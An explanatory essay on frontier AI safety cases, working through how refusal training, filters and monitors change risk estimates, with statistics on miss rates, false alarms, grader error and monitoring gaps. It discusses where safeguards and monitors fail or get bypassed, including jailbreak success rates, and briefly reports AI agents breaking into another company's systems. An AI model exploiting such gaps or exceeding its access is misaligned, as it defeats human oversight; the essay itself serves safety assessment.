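# How added safeguards affect uncertainty in an AI system's safety case

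## What a safety case is and where safeguards enter it

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms, railways and military aircraft. Since 2024, researchers, companies and governments have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Usually the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and whoever decides on release relies on the result. Developers add filters, monitors and other safeguards around a model hoping to strengthen the safety case, but they must then also show that each safeguard works, and parts of that are hard to test.

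*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts of a safety case. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's sketch, the system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, such as the model version, who can access it and how, which safeguards are in place, and how long the case is valid. Arguments break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and evidence (test results, expert judgement, records of procedures) supports the smallest of these claims. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A list of good practices is not a safety case, because a developer can follow every recommended practice and still release a dangerous system.

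A claim, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put it in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, is a statement about a property of a particular object that is either true or false. The claim that the whole case argues for is the top claim. Each step down from it also needs a side-claim, which is the claim that the step itself is valid. A small tree shows how the pieces fit. It simplifies the template that Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safety case template for frontier AI* for the risk that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks:

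- Top claim: deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Side-claim: conventional and novel attacks together make up all of the cyber risk.
  - Sub-claim: the model gives attackers no dangerous help with conventional attacks.
    - Side-claim: a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones.
    - Evidence: on tasks in finding software vulnerabilities, the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice.
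  - Sub-claim: the model poses no risk of novel attacks.
    - Evidence: the developer has arrangements to monitor for new kinds of attack, revise the case and respond.

Every piece of evidence in such a tree can be accurate while the top claim is false. If the test tasks were unlike real hacking, the low score is accurate but irrelevant. Reviewers therefore spend much of their effort on the side-claims. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise a related objection to the last branch. They say it goes straight from claim to evidence with no argument in between, so a reader cannot tell why monitoring would show that the risk is absent.

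### From reactors to language models

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and a derailment at Clapham in 1988. Each time, regulators moved from detailed rules to goals, and left operators to work out how to meet them and to justify their approach. The regulators reasoned that operators know their own plant best and that rules lag behind technology.

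The record of safety cases is mixed. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, the official review described how a safety case can turn into paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt safety cases because the idea is plausible, without conclusive evidence that it works. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think well of safety cases. This is weaker support than accident statistics would be, but such statistics are hard to get because accidents are rare.

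The practice reached frontier AI in 2024. That March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out a framework for arguing that an advanced AI system will not cause a catastrophe. The papers by Buhl and Goemans followed within months, and the British government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme. Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safety cases to their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, complain that this literature uses the name but omits much of the method. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that testing before release is only one step among many. AI safety cases have mostly relied on tests of a finished model.

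Developers have since begun to extend the idea to earlier stages. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By 18 November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk* listed them among OpenAI's new processes.

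### It cannot, or it could but safeguards prevent it

There are two main ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a given harm. An inability argument is that the model lacks the skill to cause it. A safeguard argument is that measures in and around the model stop the harm even if the model has the skill.

Clymer and colleagues describe how an inability argument usually works. A red team, a group the developer asks to attack the system, lists the ways users or the model could cause the harm if nothing restricted them. The team then designs test tasks that anyone using those methods would have to master. The developer trains the model specifically on these tasks, to draw out any hidden ability, and shows that it still fails them. If the argument succeeds, it does not depend on anything outside the model working, so it would hold even for a copy on an unmonitored server.

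Their framework divides the alternatives more finely than the pair used here. *Control* arguments rely on restrictions and monitoring around the model, *trustworthiness* arguments on the model's own reliable behaviour, and *deference* arguments on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, doesn't fit neatly into one category. It changes the model's own behaviour, which is what trustworthiness arguments rely on, but developers combine it with filters and monitors as another barrier. For a case about misuse, it is simplest to treat all three as safeguards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) keeps the broad division, using a hierarchy of inability, control and alignment, where alignment is close to trustworthiness.

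As models become more capable, developers are pushed from inability arguments towards safeguards, because once a model passes the dangerous tasks, the sub-claim that it cannot do them is false. Buhl and colleagues expected in 2024 that early safety cases would rest on inability and that later ones could not. The change can come before anyone has proved that the model is dangerous. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), reported OpenAI's finding of 7 August 2026 that its Astra model may have critical cybersecurity capabilities. That possibility is enough to defeat an inability argument, which needs positive evidence that the model lacks those capabilities.

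OpenAI's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length, provides for a Safeguards Report. In it the company lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to particular safeguards, describes how effective those safeguards are, and assesses the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Everything after the first item depends on how well the safeguards perform. The cyber template above is designed as an inability case, but even its last branch relies on safeguards, namely monitoring and a promise to respond, which give no evidence of what the model can do.

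Adding safeguards also changes the kind of evidence in a safety case. A capability test measures a model against a fixed set of tasks, while a safeguard test measures it against people who are trying to get around the safeguard and who learn as they go. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore treats the safety case as something developers must keep revisiting as new methods of evasion appear and more people try them.

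### An assistant with three safeguards

The example here is an AI assistant that anyone with an account can use over the internet. Capability tests have shown that, without safeguards, the model could give a novice real help towards some large-scale harm, so its safety case cannot use an inability argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same position but has a longer list of safeguards, including identity checks and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Three safeguards are enough for this example.

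The stack has three layers. The first is refusal training. The second is a filter, a smaller AI model that scores each request before the assistant receives it and each answer before the user sees it, and blocks whatever it scores as harmful. The third is a monitor that scans each account's record for suspicious patterns and alerts human responders, who can suspend the account.

To claim in the safety case that a safeguard reduces risk by some amount, the developer has to support at least five assertions about the safeguard.

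| Assertion | Refusal training | Filter | Monitor and responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| It covers the relevant cases | The model recognises harmful requests in other languages, in code and in disguise | The filter recognises every type of harmful content in the threat model | The monitor detects harm spread over many innocent-looking messages |
| It runs on all traffic | Every version on offer has had the training | No product, partner or test interface bypasses the filter | Records from every account reach the monitor |
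| It acts in time | The refusal comes before any harmful detail | The block comes before the user sees the text | The alert comes while the attempt is still under way |
| Someone responds | Staff correct the training when users find a way round it | Staff follow up accounts with repeated blocks | A person on duty reads the alert, judges it rightly and has authority to act |
| It still works after the next model update | New training has not eroded the refusals | The filter recognises harmful content in the new model's answers | The new model's activity leaves traces that the monitor can detect |

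Some of these claims are harder to support than they look. Coverage is one example. Clymer and colleagues include in their case a separate claim that the harmful requests in the test set represent what misusers will ask. The developer can only argue for this from threat modelling, because those misusers have not yet appeared.

The assertion about traffic can fail if the monitor doesn't cover every setting where the model is deployed. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its monitoring covers "most" of the settings in which it deploys frontier models, inside and outside the company, and every internal setting where the model has tools. A safety case can credit a monitor only in the settings where it runs, so a developer who has measured the monitor's performance must also say what share of use falls outside it and whether misusers could reach those unmonitored settings.

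How much credit a monitor deserves in a safety case depends on whether people can respond before the harm occurs. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring of training, evaluation and other model activity that involves tools. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If everyone meets these targets, the pause comes up to about an hour after the first sign. With the same delay, a monitor on the assistant would deserve almost no credit against a user who needs one dangerous answer, because the user has it within seconds. It would deserve credit against misuse as Clymer and colleagues define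 it, because an attempt takes a novice more than two weeks of effort.

Improving a safeguard complicates the safety case because it changes the system that the developer tested. In the misuse safety case of Clymer and colleagues, the developer retrains the assistant and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks. This is good security practice, but by the second day users face a slightly different system from the one evaluated. The safety case therefore claims that the tested safeguards are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones, and that the safeguards will stay effective for as long as the deployment lasts. A company that builds its product on someone else's model has less basis for such claims because, as Lee and colleagues note, the supplier may change the model without notice.

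### Misses, false alarms and two sorts of uncertainty

Most of the five assertions eventually show up in one number. The miss rate of a safeguard is the share of harmful cases that it fails to stop. For the monitor, an alert that nobody reads counts as a miss, just as a failure to raise the alert does. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the safeguard wrongly blocks or flags. The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that every layer of the stack fails to stop. For layers A, B and C:

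- miss rate of A = P(A fails to stop it | the case is harmful)
- false alarm rate of A = P(A blocks or flags it | the case is harmless)
- joint miss rate = P(A, B and C all fail to stop it | the case is harmful)

Suppose a developer tests each layer separately on the same 1,000 harmful requests. Refusal training fails on 200, the filter on 100, and the monitor with its responders on 150, so their miss rates are 20%, 10% and 15%. The joint miss rate, meaning the share of requests that get past all three layers, could be anywhere from zero to 10%. It cannot exceed 10% because the filter alone stops 900 of the requests. The developer cannot calculate the joint rate from the three separate rates and has to know which requests got past which layers.

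The filter's miss rate also depends on which requests are counted. Of the 100 requests that the filter misses, 60 might be among the 200 that got past refusal training. Its miss rate on those 200 would then be 30%.

False alarms affect safety as well as customers' patience. If the assistant handles a million harmless requests a day and the monitor flags 0.1% of them, responders receive 1,000 false alerts daily. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about twenty people working full time. If a developer makes the monitor more sensitive to catch more misuse, responders may get more alerts than they can read, and the true alerts will wait in the same queue as the false ones.

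Each of these rates has two kinds of uncertainty, which call for different remedies. The first is chance variation. Even if the developer knew that the joint miss rate was 1%, and users sent 1,000 harmful requests a month, the number that got through would vary around ten, falling between about four and sixteen in most months. Testing cannot reduce that variation. The second is lack of knowledge, since the developer does not know whether the true rate is 1% or 3%. Further tests can reduce this uncertainty where it comes from variance, the scatter of estimates from small samples, but more tests of the same kind do not correct bias, such as that caused by a test set that is easier than real attacks.

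Lack of knowledge also creates uncertainty about the argument as a whole. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a probability stated within a claim from confidence in the claim. It gives the example of a forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow. If past forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the prediction. That 95% measures the reliability of the forecasting and is separate from any probability stated in the forecast. AI safety cases are too new to have a comparable track record, so a confidence figure for one has to come from judging the argument and its evidence.

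A developer therefore has to choose how strong a claim to make. "The assistant poses no cyber risk" is a strong claim that deserves little confidence. "The probability of misuse causing more than a stated amount of damage is at most Z%" is weaker, but a reviewer may have better grounds to believe it. A developer who adds another layer of safeguards will usually want to claim a smaller Z, and confidence in that figure then depends on five more assertions.

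## What adding a safeguard does to a risk estimate

The simplest measure of residual risk for the assistant is the number of harmful attempts a year that get past every layer. If users make N harmful attempts and the first layer has miss rate m1, then N × m1 attempts reach the second layer. The second layer lets through a share m2 of those, and so on down the stack:

residual risk = N × m1 × m2 × ... × mk

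The product is exact because each miss rate m is measured only on the attempts that reach its layer. Miss rates measured on all attempts can replace these only if the layers fail independently.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as a longer product of the same kind, multiplying how often a harmful chain of events starts by the probability that it runs to the end and the harm it does. For cyberattacks, the factors are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success. A safeguard's miss rate is one more probability in the chain. Data on harm from AI are scarce, so they ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each factor. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for every factor and combines them to produce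 a range for the total risk. The method still needs evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applied it to cyber and biological misuse and found the biological evidence too limited to support a quantitative floor.

### Bias and variance

A developer who adds a second layer can leave it out of the estimate or put it in. An estimate that leaves it out describes a system without the layer, so it overstates the risk of the deployed system if the layer works. Putting the layer in removes that error but introduces m2, which the developer then has to estimate. Statisticians have a formula for trade-offs of this sort:

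mean squared error = bias² + variance

If the developer could repeat the whole measurement many times with fresh test sets, the estimates would vary. Their mean squared error is their average squared distance from the true value, their bias is the gap between their average and the true value, and their variance is their average squared distance from their own average. In these terms, leaving a working safeguard out of the estimate produces bias, and including it replaces that bias with another source of variance.

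The same trade-off appears in mathematical modelling generally. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) calls it the conjecture of O'Neill. A model that is too simple misses important features and makes systematic errors, while a model with too many estimated parameters becomes imprecise because the error in each parameter carries through to the result. The conjecture applies to a safety case to the extent that its risk estimate is a model with an estimated parameter for each safeguard. It also assumes that whatever is added to the model describes something real.

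A safety case that ignores the filter can give a narrow risk range only for a system that nobody is running, so the omission adds no knowledge of the deployed risk. *Spatio-temporal data mining in ecological and veterinary epidemiology* (2016) describes a similar problem in climate modelling. Early models omitted important factors, which hid the uncertainty about those factors. Later models included them and gave less certain results.

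The new parameter is often hard to estimate for an AI safeguard because the safeguard is itself a learned model. Rueß and Burton (2022) make this point in *Safe AI* about machines such as self-driving cars. Engineers use machine learning to cope with incomplete and noisy sensor data, but the algorithms bring "yet another class of uncertainties". Similarly, a developer who adds a filter because an assistant's answers are hard to predict must also predict the filter's outputs.

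### Two layers and 1,000 attempts

Suppose that users make 1,000 harmful attempts a year, and that the developer has tested the first layer thoroughly and the second only a little. The developer's median estimate of the miss rate is 0.10 for each layer, which means it thinks the true rate is as likely to be above 0.10 as below it. For the first layer, the natural log of the miss rate has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.35. For the second layer, the standard deviation is 1.0, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.

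Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the variances of the logarithms add:

0.3² + 1.0² = 1.09, so the combined log standard deviation is √1.09, or about 1.04

If each logarithm follows a bell curve, the results are as follows. (The bell curve is an approximation, which leaves about a 1% chance that the second layer's miss rate is above 100%.)

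| Successful attempts a year | First layer only | Both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 10 |
| Mean | 105 | 17 |
| 5th percentile | 61 | 1.8 |
| 95th percentile | 164 | 56 |
| 95th percentile divided by median | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Confidence in "under 200" | 99% | 99.8% |
| Confidence in "under 50" | 1% | 94% |
| Confidence in "under 20" | near 0 | 75% |

Absolute uncertainty has fallen, with the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles narrowing from 103 attempts to about 54, but relative uncertainty has risen, because the top of that range was 2.7 times the bottom and is now about 31 times. It can therefore be correct to say that the new safeguard made the risk more uncertain or less uncertain, depending on the measure. If the limit on acceptable harm is an absolute number, such as 50 successful attempts a year, the absolute range matters, and the second layer has helped a great deal.

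Before adding the second layer, the developer could claim "under 200 a year" with 99% confidence. With the layer in place, the developer can claim "under 20" with only 75% confidence. Confidence is lower because the new claim is stricter, while confidence in "under 200" has risen slightly. In general, a miss rate cannot exceed 1, so N × m1 × m2 is never larger than N × m1. For any threshold, the risk is therefore at least as likely to be below it with the second layer as without, unless the new safeguard weakens other layers or attracts more attempts.

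It is fairer to compare the claims that the developer can make at the same level of confidence. At 99% confidence, the claim improves from "under 201" to "under 113", a reduction of less than half, although the median fell tenfold. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the second layer, which contributes 1.00 of the total log variance of 1.09. If the developer tested that layer until its log standard deviation was also 0.3, confidence in "under 20" would rise from 75% to about 95%. Perfect knowledge of the first layer would barely raise that confidence above 75%.

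Wide uncertainty also raises the mean, even when the median stays the same. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) show how this affects the safety integrity levels that engineers use to grade safety functions, each of which covers a tenfold range of failure probability. They took a function whose most likely failure probability was 0.003 per demand, well inside the range from 0.001 to 0.01, and widened the uncertainty around it. The mean rose from 0.004 to 0.01, the edge of the next worse level. They also asked 12 experts to judge a real case study. Leaving aside three who gave the system very high failure rates, the experts were about 90% confident that it belonged in that same range or better, yet their judgements implied a failure probability of 0.01.

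The mean matters because *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends basing thresholds for misuse on expected harm, which is a mean. The second layer cuts the mean risk about sixfold, from 105 to 17, rather than tenfold. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a rule of thumb by which safety assessors often credit a system with one level less than the evidence seems to support. For the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, assessors weakened the reliability claim by a factor of ten because of doubts about how the software had been developed.

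*Mind the hubris* (Puy and Saltelli, 2022) argues that uncertainty tends to grow rapidly as large environmental models gain parameters. Among k uncertain parameters there are 2^k − k − 1 possible interactions, or four for three parameters and 26 for five, and multiplying the parameters together is enough to produce them. The effect is milder when a risk estimate simply multiplies the miss rates of safeguard layers, because the logarithms only add. If five layers have independent errors and a log standard deviation of 0.5 each, their combined log standard deviation is 1.1, not the 2.5 that summing them would give. The warning matters more when layers affect one another, because the developer then also needs estimates for combinations of layers. A larger model also gives people more chances to make mistakes. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists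 data-entry errors and bugs in code among the drawbacks of added complexity.

### When the layer depends on an assumption

So far the second layer has worked roughly as well as its tests suggested. But its measured miss rate may depend on an assumption that the tests never checked, for example that no partner's interface bypasses the filter. Let a be the probability that the assumption is false, and suppose that the layer then stops nothing. Averaged over both possibilities, its miss rate is:

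effective miss rate = (1 − a) × m + a

If a is 5% and the measured miss rate, m, is 1%, the effective rate is 5.95%. If the developer improves the filter so that m falls tenfold to 0.1%, the effective rate falls only to 5.1%. If the developer instead leaves the filter unchanged and checks the interfaces until a is down to 1%, the effective rate falls to 2.0%.

The 5.95% miss rate is an average of two possible cases. Of 1,000 attempts that reach the filter, either about ten get through or all of them do, and the developer doesn't know which. A safety case should therefore give a and m separately as well as the average. If there is a 5% chance that the filter stops nothing, the developer cannot be more than 95% confident that it stops anything. Passing more tests that rely on the same assumption doesn't raise that limit.

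Bloomfield and colleagues derive the same formula from a worst case. Suppose an expert will say only that, with probability 1 − x, a system's failure probability is below y. At worst, the failure probability is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on any one occasion is then x + y − xy, the formula above with x in place of a and y in place of m. A developer who needs this figure to be below one in 1,000 must therefore have a doubt, x, of less than one in 1,000, even if y is zero. That much confidence in an assumption about how attackers will behave seems hard to justify.

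The worst case is often too pessimistic, though. If a partner's interface bypasses the filter but carries only half of the harmful attempts, the filter still stops nearly all of the rest, and the effective miss rate is about 3.5%. Other layers also limit the damage. In the 1,000-attempt example, a 5% chance that the second layer does nothing reduces confidence in "under 20" from 75% to 71%. Confidence in "under 200" stays above 99%, because the first layer nearly achieves that by itself. An unverified assumption reduces confidence most when the claimed risk reduction is close to the most the layer could deliver.

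### Small risks and flawed arguments

The same reasoning applies to the argument as a whole. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that the report has really given the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

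P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe. The second term is then one in a million. This makes the total risk about a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine the safety report for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. An important part of the report took about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of one kind of disaster was below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000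 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%. Tegmark and Bostrom did find a gap in the reasoning, after the accelerator had been running for five years. The report had used the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people could only ever observe a world that had survived. Their corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. A flaw in an argument weakens the support for its risk estimate but doesn't show that the risk is high.

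Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument tends to raise a probability as low as one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher, though they accept that doubt could lower an ordinary probability as easily as raise it. Miss rates near zero also have more room to rise than to fall. If a developer claims a 1% miss rate and is wrong, the true rate can be at most one percentage point lower but up to 99 points higher.

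This matters for safety cases with very small targets, such as the limit of one in ten million a year in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in 1,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw has to be below one in 10,000, or the total exceeds the limit however small the calculated risk is. Adding another safeguard that only lowers the calculated risk doesn't change this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point in a legal context. It reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster, and objects that the chance of the estimate itself being wrong is far larger.

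Ord and colleagues admit that both terms for the flawed argument are hard to estimate, and their own numbers are illustrations. But they think a second argument can make up for a flaw in the first if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments. The first was that any black holes would decay almost at once. The second was that if they did not decay, they would be unable to shed their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. The third was that even if both of those arguments were wrong, black holes would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail, whereas one error in the 30 steps of the Brookhaven argument could have undermined it.

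A second safeguard can help in the same way. Suppose two layers each have a measured miss rate of 1% and a 5% chance of resting on a false assumption, and the two assumptions are independent. The effective joint miss rate is 5.95% × 5.95%, or about 0.35%. This is 35 times worse than the 0.01% a developer would get by multiplying the measured rates, but about 17 times better than one layer alone. Reducing the first layer's measured miss rate, even to zero, could not achieve that improvement. If both layers depend on the same assumption, the joint rate is still about 5%.

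### A cautious error for an incautious one

A false assumption about the new layer biases the risk estimate, making the system look safer than it is. This is a weakness in the bias-variance account, which treats the layer as a source of variance.

In the 1,000-attempt example, suppose the second layer works as estimated, so ten attempts a year succeed. A developer who leaves the layer out of the estimate is typically wrong by about 100 attempts, and one who includes it by about 25 (these are root-mean-square errors). Now suppose the layer does nothing and 100 attempts succeed. The developer who left it out is typically wrong by about 32 attempts, in either direction. The developer who included it is typically wrong by about 86, and the estimate is nearly always too low.

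A developer who cared only about mean squared error would include the layer unless the chance that it did nothing was above about 59%. No safety reviewer should accept that threshold, because squared error gives equal weight to an estimate that is too high by 50 and one that is too low by 50. The first may delay a useful product, while the second may lead a company to release a dangerous one. Including the layer may replace the error from leaving it out, whose direction is known, with an error of unknown size in the dangerous direction.

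In climate policy, additions to models have made them more optimistic. After the Paris agreement of 2015, modellers extended the models that governments use to assess climate policy so that they could reach the target of 1.5°C of warming. According to Puy and Saltelli, the new modules reached it by assuming heavy worldwide use of technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. These technologies were in their infancy, but the models assumed that they would work as expected 15 years later. The models became more detailed, but the new detail might have been wrong. AI developers may also be tempted to make optimistic additions, since they choose which safeguards to model and usually want to release the product. An estimate can also become too optimistic after release, as people find new ways around the safeguards. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, warns that parts of the route to harm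 that don't involve AI may also become easier, so N can rise as well.

A developer can also include the layer but claim less than the tenfold reduction in the central estimate. The 95th percentile of the second layer's miss rate is about 0.52, so a cautious developer would claim that the layer roughly halves the risk. If the layer does nothing, the risk estimate is then too low by a factor of about two instead of ten.

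This caution also has drawbacks. Clymer and colleagues describe their model of how much an assistant helps misusers as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Cautious choices are one response, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. Caution also compounds when a developer applies it to each layer separately. Multiplying the 95th percentiles of the two layers in the example gives 85 successful attempts a year, while the 95th percentile of the product is 56. A developer who wants 95% confidence in the total should therefore combine the full ranges first and then take the percentile.

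## How the failure rate of one safeguard is measured, and with what error

To measure a filter's miss rate, a developer collects harmful requests, runs them through the system, has a person or an AI model grade each result as stopped or missed, and divides the misses by the number of requests. Each step can make the reported rate too high or too low. In its recommendations *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), Anthropic warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [test] behind it". For example, when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

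The developer must first decide what counts as a miss. Refusals are easy to count, but Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic considers refusal rates alone an incomplete measure. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but fail a person in crisis who needs support.

The failure rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per attempt. Suppose that a filter misses 1% of harmful messages and that the misses are independent. An attacker who sends 20 harmful messages has an 18% chance of success (1 − 0.99^20) if one answer is enough, but practically no chance if all 20 are needed. The residual risk formula uses attempts as its unit, so a developer who has measured a rate per message must work out what an attempt requires before applying the formula.

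Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change altered the behaviour. To show that a filter reduces risk, the developer also needs a test of the second kind, which compares behaviour with and without the filter. The developer can run the same requests with the filter off and on, and credit the filter only with blocking harmful answers that the assistant would otherwise have given.

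### Few misses, wide intervals

If a filter misses k of n harmful requests, its estimated miss rate is k/n. An exact binomial interval gives the range of true rates consistent with that result. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the rate at which k or more misses would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have a 2.5% chance.

| Misses in 300 tests | Observed miss rate | Exact 95% interval |
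|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.01% to 1.8% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 6.8% to 14% |

If a safeguard has no misses in n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule comes from setting (1 − m)^n, the chance of seeing no misses if the true rate is m, to 5% and solving for m. For 300 tests, the limit is about 1%. (The table has 1.2% because a two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at one end.) To claim a miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 3,000 tests with no misses, or about 4,700 with one miss.

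The relative precision of the estimate depends more on the number of misses than on the number of tests. When misses are rare, the log standard deviation is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of misses. It is about 0.3 for eleven misses and about 1.0 for one, the values for the well-tested and barely tested layers in the 1,000-attempt example. A safeguard that misses less often therefore needs more tests to reach the same relative precision. To expect eleven misses, a developer would need 110 tests of a filter that misses 10% of requests, but 11,000 tests of one that misses 0.1%.

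Earlier layers also reduce the number of cases available to test later ones. In the earlier example, only 200 of the 1,000 harmful requests got past refusal training. The filter missed 30% of those, with an interval from 24% to 37%, which would leave 60 cases to test the monitor. If the monitor missed nine of them, its miss rate would be 15%, with an interval from 7% to 27%.

All these intervals assume that the tests are independent, and 300 prompts are often ten rewordings each of 30 attacks. If the filter stops one wording, it will probably stop the others. A common approximation for the effective number of tests is

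effective n = n / (1 + (c − 1) × r)

where c is the number of rewordings per attack and r is the correlation between their results. With c = 10 and r = 0.5, the 300 tests are worth about 55, and the upper limit after no misses rises from 1% to about 5%. If all ten wordings always give the same result, the tests are worth 30 and the limit is 9.5%.

Published results can look more precise than they are. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that estimates the chance of an unsafe answer from the model's word probabilities over the first ten steps of its output. The paper reports that the filter held six published jailbreaks (methods of getting round a model's refusals) to a success rate of at most 1%. The attack prompts came from two public benchmarks, 100 from each. One success in 100 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.4%. This range does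 not account for attackers who adapt to the filter.

### When the grader makes mistakes

A developer with 10,000 test results will usually have an AI model grade them. Suppose the true miss rate is 0.1%, and the grader detects 95% of real misses but wrongly marks 1% of stopped cases as misses. The grader finds nine or ten of the ten real misses, and also marks about 100 of the 9,990 stopped cases as misses. The developer therefore measures a miss rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, even though the grader is right 99% of the time.

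In general, with sensitivity for the share of real misses that the grader detects and specificity for the share of stopped cases that it correctly marks as stopped:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

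In the example, the corrected rate is (0.01094 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.1%, which matches the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for AI graders. It also recommends estimating sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of labelled cases and reporting a confidence interval around the corrected rate.

For a good safeguard, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either changes the result a lot. Suppose the grader wrongly marks 1% of stopped cases as misses. If the developer believes the figure is 0.9%, the corrected miss rate is 0.2%, twice the true rate. If the developer believes it is 1.1%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. To estimate the grader's false-mark rate to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 stopped cases. They would get a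 more precise miss rate by grading 38,000 test results themselves, which would turn up about 38 misses and give an interval from 0.07% to 0.14%. It takes less work to have people recheck only the 109 or so cases that the grader marked as misses. This removes the false marks and leaves only the 5% of real misses that the grader overlooked.

When the reported rate is lower than the grader's rate of false marks, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used an AI classifier to count similar pairs across reviewers of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. Its classifier was wrong on 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so reported rates below 3.2% became zero, but an exact confidence interval for that error rate runs from 0.7% to 9%. Reporting such a zero as "no misses" in a safety case would be a mistake, because grader error can produce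 a zero even when the safeguard misses some cases.

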